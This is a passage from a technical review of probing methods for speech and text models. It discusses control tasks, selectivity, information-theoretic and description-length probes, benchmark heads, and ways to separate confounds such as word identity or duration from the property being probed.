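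One likely reason for these failures is that engineers designed such methods to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. When the same words occur in the training and test data, memorising their tags helps as much in testing as in training, so there is little gap to narrow. Researchers disagree about how much to restrict a probe, but default settings clearly leave far more capacity than the part-of-speech task needs. Researchers still use probes with hidden layers. Tanibata and colleagues, for example, used them in 2026 to track HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 through training.

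### A reversal between layers

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer was better than its second for part of speech, and the linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%). But its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0, because control task accuracy fell from 71.2% on the first layer to 65.2% on the second.

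Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes use a word's identity as a cue to its part of speech. Probes on the second layer have less access to this cue but are nearly as accurate, so they must be getting more from other information.

They also tested an untrained recurrent network that took ELMo's word vectors as input. The linear probe scored 96.3% on it, only 0.3 points below its score on ELMo's second layer, so by this comparison training added almost nothing. But selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer. Training may therefore have changed what the probe relied on while barely changing its score.

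This doesn't prove that the second layer represents parts of speech better, because a layer can gain selectivity just by losing information about which word it is processing, even if its information about grammar stays the same. The reversal also isn't universal. The paper describes the second layer as more selective for all probes and both tasks, but in its table the bilinear probe for heads has a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

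*Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) redefines "selectivity" as the difference between a probe's accuracy on real labels and its accuracy on shuffled labels, divided by the shuffled-label accuracy. Because accuracy on shuffled labels is near chance, the result depends heavily on the number of classes. The paper treats values above 0.5 as a sign of genuine linguistic patterns, but a balanced two-way task needs 75% accuracy to reach 0.5, while a balanced ten-way task needs only 15%.

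### The objection from prompting

A more serious difficulty is that two tests of memorisation can rank the same probe in opposite ways. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) probed GPT-2, a text model from 2019, without a separate classifier. They placed 200 trainable vectors, called a prefix, in front of each sentence and had the model produce the part-of-speech tag as if it were the next word. They trained only the prefix on the labels and kept GPT-2's weights fixed. They compared this method with two ordinary probes, both on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. The table gives accuracies in percent.

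| Method | Trained, real tags | Trained, control | Random, real tags | Random, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Probe with hidden layer | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Majority | 12.58 | 6.58 | 12.58 | 6.58 |

Prompting barely beats the majority baseline on the random network, so it seems to learn the least by itself. On the trained network, however, it seems to memorise the most, with the highest control accuracy and a selectivity of only 19.80, compared with 40.81 for the linear probe. Li and colleagues attribute this conflict to the control task, which they say relies on the assumption that accuracy on random labels reflects only the probe's ability. But all three methods did much worse on the control task when GPT-2 had random weights, so control accuracy must also depend on the representation.

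They are right about this, and it contradicts the claim in Hewitt and Liang's abstract that only the probe itself can learn a control task, though not the rest of that paper. The probe has to recognise the word before it can look up the tag, and Hewitt and Liang's explanation of the two ELMo layers depends on words being easier to recognise in one than in the other. Control accuracy measures both how easy the items are to recognise and how many arbitrary labels the probe can attach to them.

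The two rankings can both be correct, because one test uses random weights and the other uses trained ones. The prefix acts only through GPT-2's own layers, so it can do almost nothing when those layers are random. With trained layers, it can attach arbitrary tags to most words. Its 94.28% on the real tags may therefore include a good deal of memorisation, and its failure on random weights does not rule this out. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method has trainable parameters and could learn some of the task by itself.

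The objection is still partly valid, because a difference in selectivity between two layers or two models may come from how easily the probe can recognise words in them, even if they represent the same information about grammar. Even the comparison between the two ordinary probes is confounded, because the linear one used only GPT-2's last layer and the other used a weighted mixture of all its layers.

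Li and colleagues ran the control task on an untrained GPT-2 as well as the trained one, which helps to interpret the untrained baseline. On the untrained network, the probe with a hidden layer scored 47.89% on real tags and 45.71% on random tags. This gap of about two points is smaller than the six-point gap between the two majority baselines, so memorising words could account for nearly all of the probe's accuracy. On the trained network, the gap between real and random tags was 24 points.

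### Control tasks for speech

The part-of-speech control can be used almost unchanged on word vectors from a speech model, but not on phones. Suppose that each of 37 phones gets a different random label, so that every "p" becomes a 7 and every "s" a 12. This only renames the phones, so a probe that recognises phones scores exactly as well as before. Selectivity is therefore zero, whatever the probe's capacity. If the labels were drawn independently, about 13 of them would go unused and some phones would share a label, but the probe would still have to do little more than recognise phones.

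The control works for ELMo because thousands of words share 45 tags, so assigning tags to words at random breaks up the grammatical groups. A control for phones likewise needs items that each occur with several phones and recur in the test data, such as words, speakers or recordings.

A control for words can give each position in each word its own random label, so that the vowel in "cat" always gets one label and the vowel in "man" another. Forced alignment also derives the real phone labels from the words. A probe that recognised the word and the position within it could therefore label phones well without using anything that instances of the same phone share, and this control would show how accurate that strategy could be. A control for speakers gives one random label to everything a person says, which suits probes for dialect or other properties of people. If frames from one recording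 can appear in both training and test data, giving each recording a random label tests whether the probe can exploit background noise or the microphone.

Random labels for phones become useful when the real task sorts phones into broad groups, such as vowels and consonants. The control then labels an arbitrary set of phones "yes". A linear probe might do very well on this control, because 39 phones have only 39 average vectors, and by Cover's theorem a flat boundary in 768 dimensions can split 39 points in general position into any two groups. If a layer keeps the phones far enough apart, the probe can learn "vowel or not" and an arbitrary set of phones about equally well. A high score on vowels would then show that the layer distinguishes phones, but not that it represents vowels as a group.

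Scores on a word-based control would also mean something slightly different in speech. A text model receives the same input vector every time "table" occurs, while two recordings of "table" are never identical. A low control score might therefore mean that the probe can't memorise much, or that the layer doesn't make words recognisable. If a study uses different words for training and testing, memorising words can't produce a high test score on either the control or the real task. The control then falls to chance automatically, and its result is uninformative.

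Few speech studies seem to report such controls. Chowdhury, Durrani and Ali (2023), in *What do End-to-End Speech Models Learn about Speaker, Language and Channel Information?*, probed four networks for properties of whole utterances, including gender, dialect and the type of transmission channel. In one control, they replaced the network's vectors with random features. In another, they gave each utterance a random label while keeping the class proportions, and calculated selectivity by subtraction.

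Unlike a word, an utterance normally occurs only once in a dataset. When it does, a label drawn for each utterance can't help a probe with any other utterance, so the control amounts to shuffling the labels. This control would not detect a dialect probe that had memorised the speakers. Labels drawn for each speaker would detect this, as long as the training speakers recur in the test data. The shuffled labels of Rahul and colleagues have the same limit, although their phone and dialect probes already can't exploit familiar voices because the training and test data contain different speakers.

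Researchers working on text have met a similar problem. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a control task for parts of speech in six languages and found positive selectivity in every layer for every language except Igbo. They did not use control tasks for news topics or names, because control tasks assign labels to words, while a topic belongs to a whole text and a name can span several words. For topics and names, they used networks with random weights instead.

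Other recent work chooses the items based on what the probe could exploit. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied text models that write out their reasoning before answering. They copied single internal states from the written reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and trained a probe to predict which states would lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning led to the right answer more often, so a probe might score well just by detecting how early a state occurred.

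Two controls tested how much a probe could gain from a state's position alone. The first gives all states at the same position one random label, so the probe can succeed only by recognising the position. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. Each probe's score is how often it ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one, where chance is 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average over 25 tasks was 0.836 for the real probe, 0.615 for the first control and 0.552 for the second. The states therefore contain readable information about position, but the success rates of positions account for only a small part of the real probe's score.

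*Refit the Probe* (2026) instead moved whole sequences of labels from one input to another, so that each label kept its original position but belonged to the wrong input. On a task of tracking whether a running count is odd or even, the control probes scored between 0.498 and 0.502, close to the 0.500 expected from knowing only the position.

Both designs would suit speech. Pitch tends to fall over the course of a statement, so a probe for high and low pitch could gain some accuracy by detecting how late in the utterance a frame occurs. Shuffling the pitch labels among frames at the same relative position would measure that gain, and shuffling them within each speaker would measure the gain from telling voices apart.

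## Should a probe be small or large?

A large probe can memorise a great deal, which is one reason many researchers keep their probes small. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers should instead always use the most accurate probe they can train. The two sides disagree mostly because they want to measure different things. A small probe tests how easy it is to extract a label from a representation, while a large one estimates how much information about the label the representation contains in total.

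### The case for a small probe

A linear probe can classify phones accurately only if flat boundaries already separate them in the model's representations, whereas a large network can learn most of that separation itself. A large enough probe trained on the raw waveform is just a speech recogniser, so its accuracy is not evidence about any other model.

Linear readability also matters inside the network, because each Transformer layer begins by multiplying its input vectors by weight matrices and can therefore use linearly readable information straight away. Pimentel and colleagues accept that simple probes may reveal whether information is stored in a form that later processing can easily use.

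Researchers still apply this argument to new speech models. *Learning Speech Representations with Variational Predictive Coding* (2026) tested its representations by training a lightweight model on top of them to transcribe speech, without a dictionary or a language model, so that any improvement would come solely from the representations. "Solely" is too strong, because a different lightweight model might have favoured different representations.

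The meaning of "small" is also unclear, since the restrictions that Hewitt and Liang tried did not all have the same effect. A network with a single hidden layer can approximate practically any function if the layer is wide enough, so the number of layers is a poor measure of simplicity.

### The case for the best available probe

Pimentel and colleagues start from entropy, the average uncertainty about a label in bits. For a label T with probabilities p(t), it is

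H(T) = −Σ p(t) log2 p(t)

Four equally likely labels have an entropy of 2 bits. Let H(T | R) be the uncertainty that remains once the representation R is known. The mutual information between them is the reduction in uncertainty:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Computing H(T | R) directly would require the true probability of each label given each vector, which is unknown. A probe estimates these probabilities as q(t | r). Its expected loss on new data, the average of −log2 q(correct label), is at least H(T | R), and the excess measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. So H(T) minus the probe's expected loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. A probe with lower expected loss gives a tighter bound, so on this view there is no reason to prefer a worse one.

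They applied this to BERT, a text model, in eleven languages. For each estimate they trained 50 probes with different settings and kept the best. English part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the best probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so BERT's vectors contain at least 3.38 bits of information about the tags. A probe on fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence, left 0.39 bits. BERT's gain from context was therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the tags' entropy.

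Under this framework, Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction behind control tasks, between a representation that encodes the structure and a probe that has learned the task. They call it a false dichotomy because a probe can only learn to predict the labels of new examples from information that the representation contains. They also object to penalising memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising many words.

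The first of these points is correct, because a probe that memorises words does use information in the vectors. But its success doesn't show that the vectors group words by part of speech, which is usually what researchers want to know.

### The waveform already contains the phones

The data-processing inequality states that no function of X can contain more information about a label than X itself:

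I(T; f(X)) ≤ I(T; X)

A speech model's layers are computed from the waveform, so they can contain at most as much information as the recording, and they contain the same amount if different recordings always produce different sequences of vectors. Pimentel and colleagues make this argument for BERT and conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation.

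The untrained baseline, a HuBERT with random weights, is also a function of the waveform. If it maps different recordings to different representations, it keeps all the phone information in the waveform. The total phone information would then be the same before and after training, even though linear probes show a large difference.

The inequality only prevents the total information over the whole recording from increasing. A single frame's vector can contain more about the current phone than it did one layer earlier, because each Transformer layer draws on the whole recording. Gubian and colleagues found that phone accuracy rises towards the middle layers, so the model must have moved information between frames, made it easier for the probe to read, or both.

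Mutual information doesn't account for how hard information is to extract. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intercepted encrypted message, which contains a lot of information about the enemy's plan however hard the code is to break. Measured by mutual information, raw data is always at least as good as the best representation of it.

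Pimentel and colleagues' own results show that this matters in practice. In theory, BERT can't contain less information about the tags than fixed word vectors, because its vectors identify the word. Yet in six of the eleven languages, their estimate was lower for BERT than for fastText. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the required functions from limited data. Although they advocate large probes, they don't think total information is the quantity to pursue, and they end by urging researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously.

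Liu, Yeh and Glass (2024), in *Revisiting Self-supervised Learning of Speech Representation from a Mutual Information Perspective*, calculated the same lower bound for phones in seven speech models, including wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. They probed single frames from the last layer with a linear probe and with a three-layer network. The linear bounds ranged from 3.50 bits for wav2vec 2.0 Base to 3.87 bits for WavLM Large. The larger probe raised each bound by only 0.02 to 0.07 bits and did not change the models' ranking.

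So probe size hardly mattered for these phone labels. The differences between the models might reflect how much phone information reaches each frame, or they might shrink with a far more powerful probe. The two bounds don't show which explanation is right. Liu and colleagues interpret higher values as better access to phonetic information.

### Charging the probe for its effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a compromise that measures the effort a probe needs instead of limiting its size. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the vectors, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, a label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log2 p bits to send, which is 1 bit if p is one half and close to 0 if p is near 1.

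But the receiver doesn't start with a trained probe. In the online code, the two sides agree on a type of probe and a training procedure, then train identical probes on the labels sent so far. The sender transmits the first block without a probe, at log2 K bits per label for K possible labels. Both sides train on that block and use the result to encode the next, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total is

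L = t₁ log2 K − Σ log2 p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_(i+1) | their vectors)

where the sum runs over i = 1 to S − 1, t_i is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, S is the number of blocks, and p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples.

Take an invented case with 800 frames and four equally common phones. Once trained on all 800 frames, the probes on representations A and B both label 95% of new frames correctly. But they improve at different speeds:

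| Labels sent | Probe trained on | A: bits per label | A: bits | B: bits per label | B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 frames | 0.5 | 50 | 1.6 | 160 |
| 201–400 | 200 frames | 0.3 | 60 | 1.0 | 200 |
| 401–800 | 400 frames | 0.2 | 80 | 0.4 | 160 |
| Total | | | 390 | | 720 |

Without a probe, the labels would take 800 × 2 = 1,600 bits. A compresses them by a factor of 4.1 and B by 2.2. The final accuracy is the same for A and B, but the phones in A follow a pattern that the probe can learn from a hundred frames.

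Voita and Titov also used a variational code, whose length includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights. Its training method removes units that add more bits than they save, so training determines the probe's final size. They began with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each on the first layer of ELMo, the text model that Hewitt and Liang had probed. After training, the two hidden layers kept 55 and 35 units for real part-of-speech tags, and 272 and 260 for the random tags of the control task.

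The online code length distinguished real tags from random control tags even where accuracy was higher on the control. On ELMo's fixed word vectors, below the recurrent layers, the probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the control tags, but the real tags took 173 kilobits to transmit and the control tags took 302. Code length also distinguished the first and second recurrent layers more clearly. Accuracy on the real tags was nearly identical in the two layers, at 97.5% and 97.3%, and which layer scored higher could change with the random seed. The code lengths were 96 and 115 kilobits.

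ELMo's first layer has the shorter code here, but its second layer has the higher selectivity. The code length for the real tags doesn't measure how easily the probe learns arbitrary ones, so a short code could still come partly from recognising words, and the control task is still useful.

### What code length depends on

Whitney and colleagues object that the ranking of representations can change with the size of the dataset. In their example, the label is 1 if an odd number of certain bits in a string are 1. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, and the other is the raw string. With few examples, the noisy copy scores better on both accuracy and code length, because a probe can use it immediately. With enough examples, a suitable learning method can work out the rule from the raw string and predict every label correctly.

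The same could happen in the invented phone case. If A's loss stayed at 0.2 bits per label after the first 800 labels while B's fell to 0.1, B would make up its deficit of 330 bits after another 3,300 labels. Whitney and colleagues suggest choosing a target loss and counting the examples needed to reach it. With a target of 0.5 bits per label, A needs 100 frames and B needs between 200 and 400. The target is still somewhat arbitrary, but the researcher has to state it.

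A code length also depends on how the probe learns. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes the online code as a measure of information relative to a learning algorithm, so changing the optimiser could change the result. The number of bits also depends on the choice of code. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), the online estimate was typically several times larger than the estimate from another code. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which still uses description-length probes on text models, cites earlier work in which variational codes were often much looser than online ones. Voita and Titov, however, found that the two agreed. Comparisons between layers are therefore safer than statements about how many bits a layer contains, if the probe, its training and the data stay the same.

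Code length also does not always detect differences between models. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) used the online code on versions of CoVe, a text model, that differed in how well they performed their own task. Better versions had shorter codes overall, but the code lengths were indistinguishable over a wide range of quality.

Few studies of speech models seem to use description length. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) used the online code to look for phonological features, but in models of word forms rather than recordings. To compare languages with datasets of different sizes, it divided the length of the code without a probe by the length of the online code, as in the factors of 4.1 and 2.2 above. With speech, each block should contain new speakers, or the probe could shorten the code by recognising familiar voices and recordings.

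Ease of extraction can matter in practice. Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, tested two multilingual speech recognisers, Whisper and SeamlessM4T, on 19 languages and found that they often transcribed one gender better than the other. Pitch, loudness and speaking rate seldom explained the gap. But the more easily probes could tell male from female speakers in a language, the more the gap shifted in women's favour. This is only a correlation, but a measure that counts all the information in the waveform as present in every layer would probably have missed it.

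### Nine speech models, two sets of probes

In speech benchmarks, a probe is usually called a "head", and some heads are larger than many complete speech recognisers. In *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking*, Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023) tested how replacing the heads in SUPERB, the best-known benchmark at the time, affected the ranking of models. SUPERB fixed one fairly simple head per task.

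They compared nine models: wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and data2vec, each in a Base and a Large version, and DistilHuBERT, a compressed HuBERT. The models stayed frozen. Each head received a weighted sum of all layers and learned the weights along with its own parameters. The table gives the head sizes for Base models, in millions of parameters, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results. A correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order in both sets, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated.

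| Task | First head | Second head | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing read English (LibriSpeech) | Recurrent, 39.9 | Conformer, 11.2 | 0.97 |
| Transcribing conversational English (Buckeye) | Recurrent, 39.9 | Convolutional, 32.4 | 0.56 |
| Transcribing Welsh | Recurrent, 40.3 | Small frame-by-frame network, 1.9 | 0.62 |
| Transcribing Basque | Recurrent, 40.3 | Small frame-by-frame network, 1.9 | 0.15 |
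| Verifying speakers | X-vector, 7.0 | ECAPA-TDNN, 9.2 | 0.75 |
| Recognising emotions | Average and linear, under 0.02 | ECAPA-TDNN, 7.3 | 0.34 |
| Classifying a speaker's request | Average and linear, under 0.02 | Recurrent, 42 | 0.66 |

For emotions, wav2vec 2.0 Large dropped from third place to last, while HuBERT Base rose from fourth to first. Only the ranking on LibriSpeech was stable, and it also held with a third head. Zaiem and colleagues suspect that the models are biased towards this corpus, which developers routinely include in pre-training.

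The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of probe size. For transcription, the second head was always the smaller one, and for emotions and requests, the second head could also use the order of the frames, which averaging had discarded. The low correlations show that a model's ranking depends on the head it is paired with.

Zaiem and colleagues make a good practical case for larger heads. On three tasks where the second head was larger than the first, average performance improved a lot, and small models caught up with big ones. With the larger head, DistilHuBERT verified speakers slightly better than WavLM Large did with the smaller head, although DistilHuBERT is less than a tenth of WavLM Large's size. Simple heads may therefore have encouraged developers to build needlessly large models.

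The improvement also carried over to new data, despite the usual worry that large heads overfit. After training for emotion recognition on English recordings, the larger heads averaged 32.2% accuracy across the tested models on non-English speech from another corpus, compared with 21.0% for the linear heads.

The larger head also drew on different layers. The linear head for emotion put nearly all its weight on one high layer, while ECAPA-TDNN spread its weight over many. When the researchers forced ECAPA-TDNN to use the linear head's layer weights, its average accuracy over four models fell from about 73% to 69%. Giving the linear head ECAPA-TDNN's layer weights made almost no difference. So which layers appear to contain emotion can depend on the probe, even when the model and the recordings are the same.

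But these results don't show that larger heads are better for finding out what a model has learned. Zaiem and colleagues also trained every head on mel spectrograms, which gives an acoustic baseline for each. These are the results for the three tasks where the second head was larger, in percent:

| Task | Models, smaller head | Spectrograms, smaller head | Models, larger head | Spectrograms, larger head |
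|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying speakers (error) | 5.2 | 9.28 | 2.78 | 3.41 |
| Recognising emotions (accuracy) | 67.66 | 48.51 | 73 | 65.7 |
| Classifying requests (accuracy) | 62.1 | 12.6 | 79.04 | 42.3 |

The larger heads improved results more for spectrograms than for the models. In emotion recognition, the models' lead over spectrograms shrank from 19 points to 7. With the larger head, two of the nine models did worse than spectrograms in speaker verification. Much of the improvement therefore came from what the head could learn from sound.

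Someone building a product can ignore this, because the system will include a head anyway and only the lowest error matters. A benchmark of usefulness should allow strong heads, and ideally several. For an analysis of content, the main finding is that the self-supervised model's lead shrinks as the head gets stronger, until a spectrogram is nearly as good a source of emotion labels. A researcher who reported only the 73% would miss this.

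### Repeating a study with a linear probe

Repeating an analysis with a different probe is a simple way to check whether the conclusion depends on the probe. Tanibata and colleagues did this in their study of how HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 develop during training. Their main probe had one hidden layer of 256 units, and they repeated the phoneme task without the hidden layer.

HuBERT is trained in two rounds. At the end of the first, after 250,000 updates, phonemes were easiest to read from layer 5. The second round trains a new network on new targets, and after the same number of updates, phonemes were easiest to read from layer 9. Tanibata and colleagues conclude that the change of targets moved phoneme information to higher layers.

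At all three checkpoints, the same layers scored best with the linear probe as with the larger one. In layers 10–12, the linear probe's average F1 rose from 0.56 at the end of the first round to 0.72 at the end of the second, while the larger probe's rose from 0.61 to 0.74. Layers 1–3 stayed flat with both. The conclusion therefore held without the hidden layer, and the shift was larger. The larger probe's advantage in the upper layers shrank from 0.05 to 0.02, which suggests that the second round made phonemes there more linearly readable as well as more readable overall.

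The best layers are less certain than this agreement suggests. Tanibata and colleagues trained each model only once, and at the end of the first round, the best layer led by less than 0.002. They base their claim on the much larger differences between groups of layers. They also ran the linear check only for phonemes, so their findings on pitch, stress and phone boundaries may depend on the hidden layer.

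## Is the probe reading the property in question or something correlated with it?

A small probe that scores well above its untrained baseline can still be detecting a confound. In that case, training did add readable information to the vectors, but the information is about something correlated with the label, not the label itself.

Suppose a probe is trained to separate nouns from verbs in recordings where nouns tend to last longer, and calling every long word a noun gives 80% accuracy. If training makes word duration easy to read from the network, the probe can score 80% on the trained network and perhaps 55% on its random copy. The 25-point gap would then reflect what the network learned about duration, not grammar. A control task that gives each word a random tag wouldn't expose the problem either, because duration doesn't help predict random tags. Control accuracy would be low and selectivity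 high.

A control task helps with one confound, the identity of the item, and so does using different items for training and testing. De Heer Kloots and colleagues separated the items for both syllables and parts of speech. Each of their 20 syllable types covered five different syllables, and no syllable occurred in both the training and test data. But a probe can still use a cue that many items share, such as length, when it is tested on new items.

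One easy check is to score the exceptions to the correlation separately. In the invented case, a probe that reads only length gets every long noun and short verb right and every short noun and long verb wrong, but the 80% average doesn't show this pattern. Often there are too few exceptions to test, or the confound is too complicated to sort by hand.

### Probing the confound by itself

A reference representation contains the suspected confound and little else. If the same kind of probe does as well on it as on the speech model's representations, the confound is enough to explain the score.

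*Wave to Syntax* (Shen, Alishahi and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to study sentence structure. A parser divides a sentence into nested phrases, which form a tree, and one of the paper's probes predicted how many levels the tree has. The probe was a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights), and its input was the average of all the frames in the utterance. Longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, so one baseline was the number of words. The other was a bag of words, which lists the words in the sentence without their order.

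Their second probe predicted how similar two trees are, measured by the share of fragments they have in common. They computed each sentence's similarity to 200 fixed sentences, once from the model's representations and once from the trees, and fitted a regression to predict the tree similarities from the model similarities. They first deleted the words from the trees so that two sentences could not count as similar just because they shared vocabulary.

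Shen and colleagues ran both probes on about 24,600 audiobook utterances and 27,500 spoken image captions, with several versions of wav2vec 2.0, a HuBERT model and two models trained with images. Scores were highest in the middle to deep layers and generally lower than those of the text model BERT. For tree depth, the middle layers scored higher than the bag of words when the probe also received the word count. Including the count makes the comparison fairer, because averaging the frames discards the utterance's length, while the entries in a bag of words add up to the number of words. From the comparison with the bag of words, they conclude that most of the syntactic information in these models is tied to words rather than abstract. They plot the gaps but don't give figures, so it is hard to tell how much "most" is.

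Comparing two scores also doesn't show whether the predictors explain the same variation. If a speech model and a bag of words each explain half the variation in tree depth, they might explain the same half or different halves.

### Giving the probe the confound

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, address this weakness by giving the probe the baseline and the representation together. The usual comparison, which they call baselined probing, is

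performance(R) − performance(B)

where R is the representation and B is the baseline. Conditional probing replaces it with

performance([B; R]) − performance([B; 0])

where [B; R] is the two vectors joined end to end, and the zeros fill the place of R so that both probes have inputs of the same size. R now gets credit only for what it adds to B, and loses nothing for lacking what B already provides.

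Baselined and conditional probing can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a word's identity, B, settles its part of speech in 90% of cases, and that R contains the answer only for the other 10%. A probe on B gets the 90% right and guesses half of the rest correctly, for a total of 95%. A probe on R gets the 10% right and, say, a fifth of the rest, for a total of 28%. A probe on both gets 100%. Baselined probing gives R a score of 28 − 95 = −67 points, which looks like a failure. Conditional probing gives it 100 − 95 = 5 points, the largest possible gain over B.

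Hewitt and colleagues measure performance in bits of "usable information". They fix a family of probes, such as all linear ones, and define the remaining uncertainty about a label as the lowest expected loss that any probe in the family can reach. If the family includes every possible function, usable information equals the mutual information that Pimentel and colleagues estimated. With only linear probes, usable information can increase from one layer to the next.

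They tested the method on ELMo, using its fixed word vectors as the baseline. The table gives the results in bits.

| Label | Layer 1, baselined | Layer 2, baselined | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine-grained tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Type of grammatical link to the head | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

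Conditional probing bears on a puzzle that Hewitt and Liang left open, in which ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy but its second layer had higher selectivity. When the probe is also given the word vectors, the first layer's lead on parts of speech shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.01–0.02. Much of the lead therefore came from information about the word itself, but the first layer still leads. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer text model, baselined probing suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information that faded was already available from the word vectors, and that the rest persisted into much deeper layers.

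In a speech study, B could be a vector for each word taken from the transcript. Shen and colleagues used a similar design in *Wave to Syntax*, where they also trained probes on the speech vectors combined with the word count or the bag of words. Either way, the control is only as good as the measurement of the confound. If B contains a rough estimate of each word's duration and the layer contains a precise one, the layer will improve the prediction just by providing a better measurement of duration.

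### Partial correlation in RSA

In RSA, researchers can control for a confound with a regression on the similarities, since there is no probe that could take the confound as an input. Chrupała and colleagues needed such a regression for their caption network because captions of similar photographs often share words, and therefore phonemes. A layer that represented only the photograph's content could then appear to represent phoneme strings.

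They used three similarities for each pair of utterances: Y between the phoneme strings, X between the network's vectors and Z between the photographs, as measured by a pre-trained image network. The coefficient of partial determination is

R²partial = (e(Y ~ Z) − e(Y ~ X + Z)) / e(Y ~ Z)

where e(Y ~ Z) is the squared error that remains when a linear regression predicts Y from Z, and e(Y ~ X + Z) is the error when it can also use X. The result is the share of the leftover error that X removes.

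Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between X and Y, 0.4 between Y and Z, and 0.6 between X and Z. Predicting Y from Z leaves 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 of the variance in Y unexplained, and adding X reduces this to 0.734. The coefficient is (0.84 − 0.734) / 0.84 = 0.126, and its square root, 0.35, is on the same scale as a correlation. The photographs therefore account for only part of the original 0.5.

After this correction, the vectors from the real network's top recurrent layers still contributed substantially to predicting phoneme similarity, so photographic similarity can't fully explain the result. The layers could still be representing whole words rather than phonemes, because two utterances that share words also share phonemes, whether or not their photographs look alike. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a further control for shared words.

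### Choosing recordings that separate the two

Statistical controls need a measure of the confound. The alternative is to choose cases where the property and the confound come apart.

In English, the "p" in "speak" is the same phoneme as the "p" in "peak", but it is not aspirated, so it sounds much like the "b" in "beak". In *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, Martin and colleagues trained one probe to group "speak" with "beak" by sound and another to group it with "peak" by phoneme. They repeated the test for "t" and "d" and for "k" and "g". Their recordings came from a database of nearly 27,000 words and 9,600 made-up words, all spoken by one person.

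The phonemic probe can group the "p" in "peak" with the "p" in "speak" without detecting the phoneme they share, by accepting any sound that is either aspirated or preceded by "s". This is possible because the vector of the "p" can easily contain traces of the "s" before it. Martin and colleagues therefore added a third class of sounds that follow an "s" but aren't "p", such as the "k" in "sky", and had the probe tell all three classes apart.

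| Probe | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By phoneme | "peak", "speak" | "beak" | "sky", "snow" |
| By sound | "peak" | "speak", "beak" | "sky", "snow" |

This stops the probe from relying on the "s" alone, but a linear probe can still use the "s" to separate "speak" from "beak" while recognising the third class by where and how the mouth forms the consonant. A stricter test would train a probe on only "peak" and "beak" and then see how it classifies "speak", since the probe couldn't learn from those two words that the "s" is useful.

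The trained networks reached the ceiling with full-size vectors, so Martin and colleagues also ran a harder test with compressed vectors. They used four further tasks to decide how much to compress. Telling consonants from vowels and telling stressed vowels from unstressed ones were positive controls, which any reasonable representation of speech sounds should pass. Telling whether the sound four positions earlier was a consonant or a vowel, and doing the same for the sound four positions later, were negative controls, which a representation of the current sound should fail. Martin and colleagues reduced the vectors to their main directions of variation and kept the number of directions that gave the widest gap between positive and negative controls. This was 16 for the speech-trained and random HuBERTs and 8 for the one trained on other sounds.

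At these sizes, the speech-trained HuBERT beat both the random network and the one trained on other sounds. In its late convolutional and early Transformer layers, it also did better on phonemes than on sounds. However, the other two networks also did better on the phonemic grouping, which is unexpected because neither was trained on English. Martin and colleagues suspect that the single speaker pronounced "speak" and "beak" less alike than most people do, and they accept that confounds may remain. The "s" is another possible explanation, because it would help the phonemic probe in any network that preserves it.

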